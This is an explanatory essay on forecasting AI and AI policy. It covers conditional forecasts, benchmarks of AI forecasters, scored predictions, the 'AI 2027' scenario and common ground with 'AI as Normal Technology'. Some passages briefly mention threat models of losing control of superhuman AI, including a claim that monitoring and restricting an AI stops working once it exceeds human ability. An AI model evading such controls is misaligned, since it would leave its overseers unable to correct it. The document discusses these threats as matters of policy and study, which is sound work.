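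Even if the government promised to do whatever the market favoured, traders could still prefer the worse option, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organisers flip the one with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B because if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organisers don't flip it, and those who bet on it get their money back.

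Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices can be badly wrong in such cases but argues that governments can avoid them. The problem arises when new information emerges after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. Hanson proposes that governments announce the timing of a decision just before making it and let people with inside information trade. Forecasters who already knew they were in a dangerous world would put the risk at 5% with the law and 10% without it, so their forecasts would reflect the law's actual benefit.

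This answers the coin example, but AI laws are a harder case. A legislature debates for months while companies release new models, and some of what legislators learn is secret. Letting them bet on the consequences of their own votes would also create conflicts of interest. Hanson's remedies seem better suited to a company board that decides on a known day.

A poll has the same problem for a different reason. If pollsters ask about the risk "if the law passes", some respondents will estimate the risk in worlds where the law passes, and others will estimate the law's effect on the risk. Both readings are reasonable, but the average of the answers measures neither quantity. Pollsters can at least make the causal question explicit, for example by telling respondents to assume that the law passed for reasons unrelated to the danger. But nobody can later score the answers, because people will see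 what happens either with the law or without it, not both.

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the biological-risk study may differ from the safeguards' true benefit, because respondents may have treated the safeguards as evidence about other conditions. The true benefit is larger if they took a screening law as a sign of danger, and smaller if they took it as a sign of a competent government that would also handle an outbreak well.

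### Randomising and adding variables

If a lottery decided whether the law passed, the law would be no more likely to pass in dangerous worlds than in safe ones, and a perfect forecaster would give the correct 1.4% and 2.8%. A government could use the lottery in only one case in 20 and ask for forecasts that apply only to those cases. That is hard to defend for a national law, but an agency could randomly choose which genetic-synthesis firms to inspect first. It would then learn how much inspections improve screening, though not how much screening reduces epidemics. The Active Site trial also assigned AI access at random, so access did not depend on the novices' skill.

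Where nobody can randomise, forecasters can add variables to their forecasts. For example, they can make separate forecasts for dangerous and safe worlds, with and without the law, and then weight them by how common each kind of world is. In the example this gives exactly the right answer, provided that forecasters can tell which worlds are dangerous. In practice they would have an imperfect indicator, such as a safety test. The table shows the results if the test is right 80% or 95% of the time in both kinds of world and legislators don't rely on it.

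| How the forecast is made | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional forecast | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Adjusted with a test that is right 80% of the time | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Adjusted with a test that is right 95% of the time | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Danger known exactly, or a lottery decides | 1.4% | 2.8% |

With the 80% test, a helpful law still looks harmful. The 95% test correctly shows that the law helps, but it misses most of the benefit. Adding the wrong variable can also make the forecasts misleading. If the law works by making companies adopt safeguards, forecasts that hold those safeguards fixed will show no effect from the law.

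The number of forecasts also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables create 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that an AI system could forecast all of them for slightly more money. At least one company is already trying something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works.

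### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. This happened quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the second quarter of 2025 professional forecasters still beat AI by a wide margin. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up on its own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the benchmark compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection matters for a ranking of people and machines, but an official mainly needs forecasts that are good, fast and cheap. (On AI progress itself, AI forecasters have done much worse.)

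Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was gradually improving but still behind top superforecasters.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) contains an example of such a misunderstanding. Panels of AI "experts" estimated the cost of ransom attacks from a data sheet, according to which 30% of victims pay and those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five panellists in each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. The error went away when the researchers stated the condition explicitly. An official can easily do the same when asking for a forecast.

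To find out whether AI can predict causes, researchers need a world they can run more than once. An early version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), from June, demonstrated the idea in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. For the full test in November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games to turn 60, then continued each 1,000 times with different random events. They took the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability, so they could score forecasts immediately.

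In one study, 24 models forecast events in games, then forecast them again after being given one true fact about what happened later. When the fact should have moved a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they moved it by the wrong amount, so on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact and relied on how often such events happened in other games.

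Much of this failure came from the models not knowing how Freeciv games tend to develop, rather than from the conditions. After the models learned the fact, their average squared error was 0.119, the same as for a forecast that is off by about 34 percentage points. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015, equivalent to being off by about 12 points. Lee and colleagues also ran the models on the lowest reasoning settings available, so the results probably understate what the best models can do.

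The models did better when the prompt explained how the system worked. Lee and colleagues described a simulated outbreak and asked the models how many people would be infected if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. The question was properly causal, because the researchers simulated the same outbreak with and without the vaccine. But the prompt stated how infectious the disease was and how well the vaccine worked, and nobody can give a model the equivalent facts about an AI licensing law.

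Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), a separate team, built a harder causal test called *CivWorldBench*. They saved Freeciv games, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour, and compared the result with an unchanged copy. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they did badly on its size. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, nine of the 11 scored below −0.3 in the main setting. Randomness in the game limits even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39.

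The models failed mainly by overreacting. Li and colleagues included placebo changes that should have made little or no difference, and the models moved their forecasts as much for these as for real ones. An AI system asked what a new law would do may therefore report a large effect merely because the question mentions a change. An official could check for this by also asking about a trivial law, such as one that renames the agency in charge. If the forecast risk falls by a similar amount, the first answer is of very little use. The check is needed even for a model that does well on ordinary questions, since models that forecast the game well were not consistently good at predicting interventions.

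It is also unclear how well results from a strategy game apply to AI policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

### Use by governments

None of these studies reports a government decision that relied on a conditional forecast about AI, and there is no well-known example. Officials may have used such forecasts without saying so. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to convince and expects people who work on AI safety to adopt automated forecasts first, for policy work and for deciding which projects to fund.

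A ministry could first try conditional forecasts on outcomes it will see soon. It could ask forecasters what share of synthesis firms would screen their orders within a year with and without a new rule, then introduce the rule in randomly chosen regions. After a year, it would know which forecasters had predicted the rule's effect correctly, and could give their views more weight when it asked about epidemics.

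## Whose AI forecasts have been accurate, and does that settle policy disputes?

AI experts have recently forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have, though both groups underestimated it. This has settled few policy disputes, because the forecasts were mostly about what AI systems can do and not what happens when people use them. Scoring is still the simplest way to resolve a disagreement about a forecast. Each side writes down its probabilities, and someone later checks whose were closer to the outcome.

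### The 2022 tournament, scored

By September 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
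|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean energy, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Part of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a habit of expecting fast progress, which helps only in fields where progress is fast.

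The four results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same advances in language models probably produced all of them. If the results were independent, the experts gave the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be 98% confident in the experts' picture of AI. If we count them as one result, the ratio is only between 2 and 4, depending on which result we use, and that person's confidence should rise only to between 68% and 79%.

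The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Near-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. This is a weak test for AI in particular, since most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. As a group, the experts forecast AI progress more accurately and were more worried about extinction from AI, but comparing two groups can't show that either difference caused the other.

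### Eighteen months of AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well.

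| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
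| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old rate. He had also misread low scores. When steady progress doubles a model's score from 2% to 4%, an equivalent step takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

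Todd was grading his own forecasts, and he chose which others to include. A different selection gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions about AI, and by September 2026 only one of the five settled predictions, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

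Both scorecards can be right. Predictions become famous partly because they are extreme, while a panel's median leaves the extremes out. Anyone who picks questions after seeing the answers can make forecasters look too timid or too excited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Setting the questions in advance would prevent most of this selective scoring.

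### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Before AI became involved, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved a second in September 2026 by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

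A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day.

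| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 published AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% that year |

LEAP (2025) asked when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems, so Alpöge's proof counts even though a person led the work. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability …* (2024) is much stricter, because it requires the AI to work without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. That date may also be too late, but the Riemann proof doesn't show that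 it is.

A single miss doesn't prove bad forecasting, since people who give 5% to twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. The 5% forecast is still harder to excuse than the 2054 forecast, because the forecasters made it only months before the event and it fits a pattern. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts deny that anything is wrong with their methods.

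But early scoring exaggerates this pattern. Nobody could have shown in 2026 that a 20% chance by 2030 was too *high*, because the event could still happen later. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and four happen each year. After one year, 96 questions are still open, and the four that have settled all make the forecaster look too cautious, even though every forecast was right.

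This can't explain every miss. The question about the share of work tasks done with AI was due to resolve on a fixed date whatever happened, and the result was again above most forecasts. But the Millennium questions would be getting far less attention if AI had solved nothing.

### How closely events have followed "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. By July they had raised the estimate to 75%.

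The average hides errors in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Actual revenue, however, was higher than in the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

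The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The scenario depends above all on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the grading gave only 17% for that. Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, while the rate of increase was close to what they had expected. The speed-up was also the hardest part of the forecast to score because, as Lifland added, nobody could observe it directly.

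New evidence on that number came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

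They then brought their forecasts forward sharply. Their milestone is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had been the soonest, with a 50% chance before 2029. All the update's authors now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

This is not yet a success for "AI 2027". In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding, an earlier step, was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasters' dates but reported somewhat more confidence in them. The November forecast is a new prediction by people whose model had just failed badly, and the events it describes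 haven't happened.

A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that the scenario has two parts. AI improves steadily until early 2027, then quickly takes over most office work. Evidence for the steady improvement is only weak evidence for the sudden change, because many people who doubt the sudden change also expected the steady improvement. Lifland agreed that there may be no obvious proof either way beforehand, but thought careful measurement could still favour one side.

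### From benchmarks to products, harm and politics

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is much weaker evidence that someone can forecast AI's diffusion. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan adds in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that downloads had not risen to match.

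Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. The work per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the same team can make 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more. Someone who correctly predicted superhuman coding could therefore still be badly wrong about how many products would result. (AI may of course speed up the testing and reviewing too.)

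In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a new technology may have to satisfy regulators in one city after another. In a well-known example from radiology, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about the job.

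Diffusion can be faster than people expect. Most forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers adopting their products. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A person can be too cautious about AI and still be quite accurate about the economy. This may turn out to be true of many of the economists who expected modest growth even from rapid AI progress.

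Forecasts of harm and politics have a worse record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reason and that companies would control what chatbots say about their feelings. He also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, but neither happened as he described. "AI 2027" also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals still compete.

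Nardo's explanation is that anyone willing to take a steady trend seriously could forecast capabilities well, but no such trend shows how voters will react to a disaster or whether the US and China will negotiate. That seems right, although the examples come from one small group of forecasters. In the licensing dispute, the engineer's good record of forecasting benchmark results gives the lawyer a reason to move towards the engineer's *p*, but little reason to accept the engineer's *q*, which depends on how criminals, customers and regulators behave.

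### Did anyone change a policy position?

A few prominent people have changed what they ask of governments after AI progress surprised them, but the evidence is thin and nobody seems to have collected the cases systematically. The clearest cases are from 2023. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and that he no longer thought so. He left Google to speak freely about the danger, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, also shortened his timeline, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and urged the US Senate to regulate. Neither had campaigned against regulation before, so this was more a change of priorities than of sides. Both were also responding to new models rather than to anyone's forecasting record.

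In an example in the other direction, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This decision was about one product, not a law. OpenAI already knew what the model could do but overestimated the harm.

More often, people change the forecast and keep the policy. The "AI 2027" forecasters had already published proposals for slowing AI development before they revised their forecast in November. Afterwards they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The new forecast made their request more urgent. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy." Marcus had already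 asked the Senate in 2023 to regulate AI, partly because he considers it unreliable, so more capable AI gives him no obvious reason to oppose regulation.

LEAP's experts have hardly changed their overall view of AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute asks them to rate AI's eventual importance on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both the first survey in 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which may have changed their views more. The institute could ask the same panellists now which AI policies they support, and ask again after the next result that most of them failed to predict.

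## What policies can people agree on while their forecasts differ?

People with very different AI forecasts have agreed on policies that cost little and would be useful in more than one possible future, such as making AI companies disclose how they test their models. They haven't agreed on expensive policies, such as a pause in AI development. The best-documented example of agreement is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, in which writers from both sides set out 11 points they share. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", both published in April 2025, disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade.

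### The two forecasts

"AI 2027" describes a scenario of superintelligence in 2027 that its authors considered plausible but faster than they expected. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both gave 2031.

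If people could lose control of AI within a few years, governments need to know what is happening inside AI companies and be able to slow them down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore favour transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and treaties under which the US and China would both hold back. Their second scenario, "AI 2040", presents their recommendations. Kokotajlo admitted to Lawfare that it is deliberately optimistic, because it assumes that the government follows them.

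The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two weeks after "AI 2027" came out. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects. But their forecast is mainly about diffusion, which they expect to be gradual even if capabilities improve quickly, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since a model's performance is not evidence for or against their view.

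They concluded that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with surprises. For example, they would fight AI-written scam emails with better spam filters instead of trying to build a model that can't write them. They rejected nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands) because it would concentrate the market. They were also wary of licences for AI models, on the principle that a state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. No forecast of AI progress would directly answer that objection to licences, although a forecast that everybody accepted would no longer be controversial.

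### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Many readers looked for a position halfway between the two. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this is "surprisingly hard to do". The two sides have different theories of how technology affects society, so combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

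The two sides disagree about what their cruxes are. The central question in "AI 2027" is whether AI will start to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed this in their essay, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the software and better software can't remove them. They conceded, though, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

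They also disagree about how fast AI is already spreading. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as evidence that it is spreading very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures may be accurate but measure different things. Researchers could resolve this dispute now by recording how doctors use AI.

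The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published a rebuttal in the summer of 2025, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's claims. The group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that the most important users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces, are adopting it quickly. It sees no reason why AI's ability to learn from few examples should stop at the human level, or why superintelligence should be meaningless or impossible. It thinks that monitoring and restricting an AI would work only while the AI was roughly as capable as people, after which the AI's goals would matter more. It also objects to setting aside risks as "speculative", as some commentators did with COVID-19 in early 2020.

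Their last argument is close to a swap test. They asked what people should do now if Narayanan and Kapoor were right and a crisis was 25, 50, 100 or even 200 years away. They answered that some common-sense precautions would still be worthwhile, just as earlier generations should have used antibiotics more sparingly. They would therefore support these precautions even under the other side's forecast. They described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

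Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that agreement on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs. They argued that even easy measures will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if people can't achieve those, there is little hope for radical ones.

### What they agreed on

The joint statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini then drafted the statement, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Its first five points are about what to expect from AI, and events have already tested some of them.

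| Shared expectation | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be mostly a tool, and automating parts of AI research won't speed it up dramatically | In doubt: METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | Not tested |
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months |
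| In early 2029 strong AGI probably won't exist, AI won't independently discover new science, and it may still fail at tasks such as booking a flight | The part about science already looks wrong for mathematics; the rest is open |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Too early to tell |

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the forecast about new science. The signatories may have meant experimental science, but they didn't define new science. People could also disagree about whether a doubling of the pace is dramatic.

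One signatory, Kokotajlo, has also changed his mind about when strong AGI will arrive. In November 2025 his median forecast was 2030, so he only barely agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later he thought that AI more competent than any human expert would probably arrive before 2029, so the signatories no longer shared that forecast.

The other six points are about policy:

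- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage the danger, while the "AI 2027" authors expect those controls to fail against superhuman AI.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The "AI 2027" authors might accept this later, with far stronger evidence of safety.
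- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have better protection.
- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

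The signatories left out nearly everything that would stop a company from building a model. They didn't take a position on a pause, licences, nonproliferation, open models or a treaty with China. They also didn't specify which companies the disclosure rules should cover or what penalties should apply.

### A 20% chance and a 50% chance

Kokotajlo had a similar conversation in November 2026 with Ege Erdil, the growth modeller who now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems before 2029 that are more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

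Their forecasts differ mostly over whether AI researchers could make ten years of progress in six months with a fixed number of chips and roughly fixed data, by continually finding ways to use them much more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But both thought the world needs a serious plan whichever of their probabilities is right. They also agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty.

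The break-even formula shows why this gap matters for some policies but not others. Suppose an intelligence explosion would cause a loss of 100 units, and *q* is the chance that a measure prevents the loss if the explosion happens. The numbers below are invented, except for the two forecasts, which I round to 20% and 50%.

| Measure | Cost | *q* | Benefit at 20% | Benefit at 50% | Breaks even at |
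|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 5% |
| Emergency planning | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 10% |
| Pause | 10 | 0.3 | 6 | 15 | 33% |

Both men should support disclosure and planning, but only Kokotajlo should support the pause. Watney makes the same point about cheap preparation in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, noting that people buy a fire extinguisher even if they don't expect a fire.

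The two sides disagree only when the pause costs between 6 and 15 units. If it cost 5, both would support it, and if it cost 20, both would oppose it. Someone who wants to win over the less worried side could therefore look for a less costly pause, perhaps a shorter or narrower one, that still averts enough of the danger.

Erdil and Kokotajlo's real disagreement about a pause probably involves more than these probabilities. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, presumably for the reason in the episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", which is a claim about what a pause would achieve. They also disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. If Erdil's *q* for the pause were 0.15 instead of 0.3, he would still oppose the pause even if he accepted Kokotajlo's forecast, because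 the benefit would be only 7.5.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules mainly because disclosure also helps with more ordinary problems. Break-even reasoning doesn't explain their support. They give no probability for an intelligence explosion, but if they put it at 1%, the benefit of the disclosure rule in the table would be 0.02, a fifth of its cost.

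The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a law that protects endangered species. One supporter believes people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass the law without deciding who is right. Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment can also agree that a driver broke a 60 mph speed limit.

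*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how lawyers who can't agree on an abstraction move to something more specific. Sunstein contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people who disagree about particular cases agree on abstract principles.

Sunstein was writing mainly about values. The AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas extended the idea to scientific uncertainty, to bring together people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about far more powerful systems. They thought such an agreement made sense if nobody was likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and a practical problem was urgent. They suggested seeking agreement on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. For example, someone worried about fraud today could support the same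 publication rule as someone worried about dangerous AI in 20 years.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, found the same pattern in the two groups' published views. They write that the groups differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this is arguably one of their root differences, but both groups support many of the same policies. They also describe a failure to agree over the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause. It gathered over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers who wanted to reduce AI's harms criticised it for emphasising speculative risks over existing ones. Some of these critics might have supported a proposal that gave fewer reasons, although others may have disliked the pause itself.

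### Can the agreement survive a higher price?

Transparency is the best example of this approach because people have agreed on it more than once. Dean Ball had objected to SB 1047 as regulation based on speculative risks, but he and Kokotajlo later proposed four requirements for leading AI developers, which they discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. These focused on transparency and whistleblower protections, as did the later joint statement.

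Transparency helps both sides find out who is right and could change what governments do later, even though a company can disclose a danger and carry on. Neither side treats it as a substitute for its other proposals. It would leave the more worried side worse off only if it reduced political support for stronger measures.

A more serious problem is that people may agree only because the rule imposes a small burden. Publishing a safety policy is a small burden for a company, but revealing how it trains its models could help competitors and foreign governments. If the burden of disclosure were 0.6 units instead of 0.1, someone with a 20% forecast would oppose the rule in the table, while someone with a 50% forecast would still support it. The split might surprise people who had never discussed their reasons. Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle for this reason, and that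 settling on one policy too early can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one.

They also warned against agreeing on principles so vague that nobody has to do anything. Sunstein notes that American legislators have often told agencies to make regulation "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to decide what those words mean. The joint statement is more specific about audits and whistleblowers, but a legislator would still have to decide what auditors may see and who pays for them, and those decisions could reopen the dispute.

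The agreement is far from covering measures that require large sacrifices, such as a pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China is much too short for the US to slow down alone. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

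Narayanan and Kapoor's framework offers little support for slowing AI development. They think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so slowing development would target the wrong stage. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead argues for making resilience central, with alignment as only one of many defences. A different forecast might still change Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They accepted in the joint statement that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

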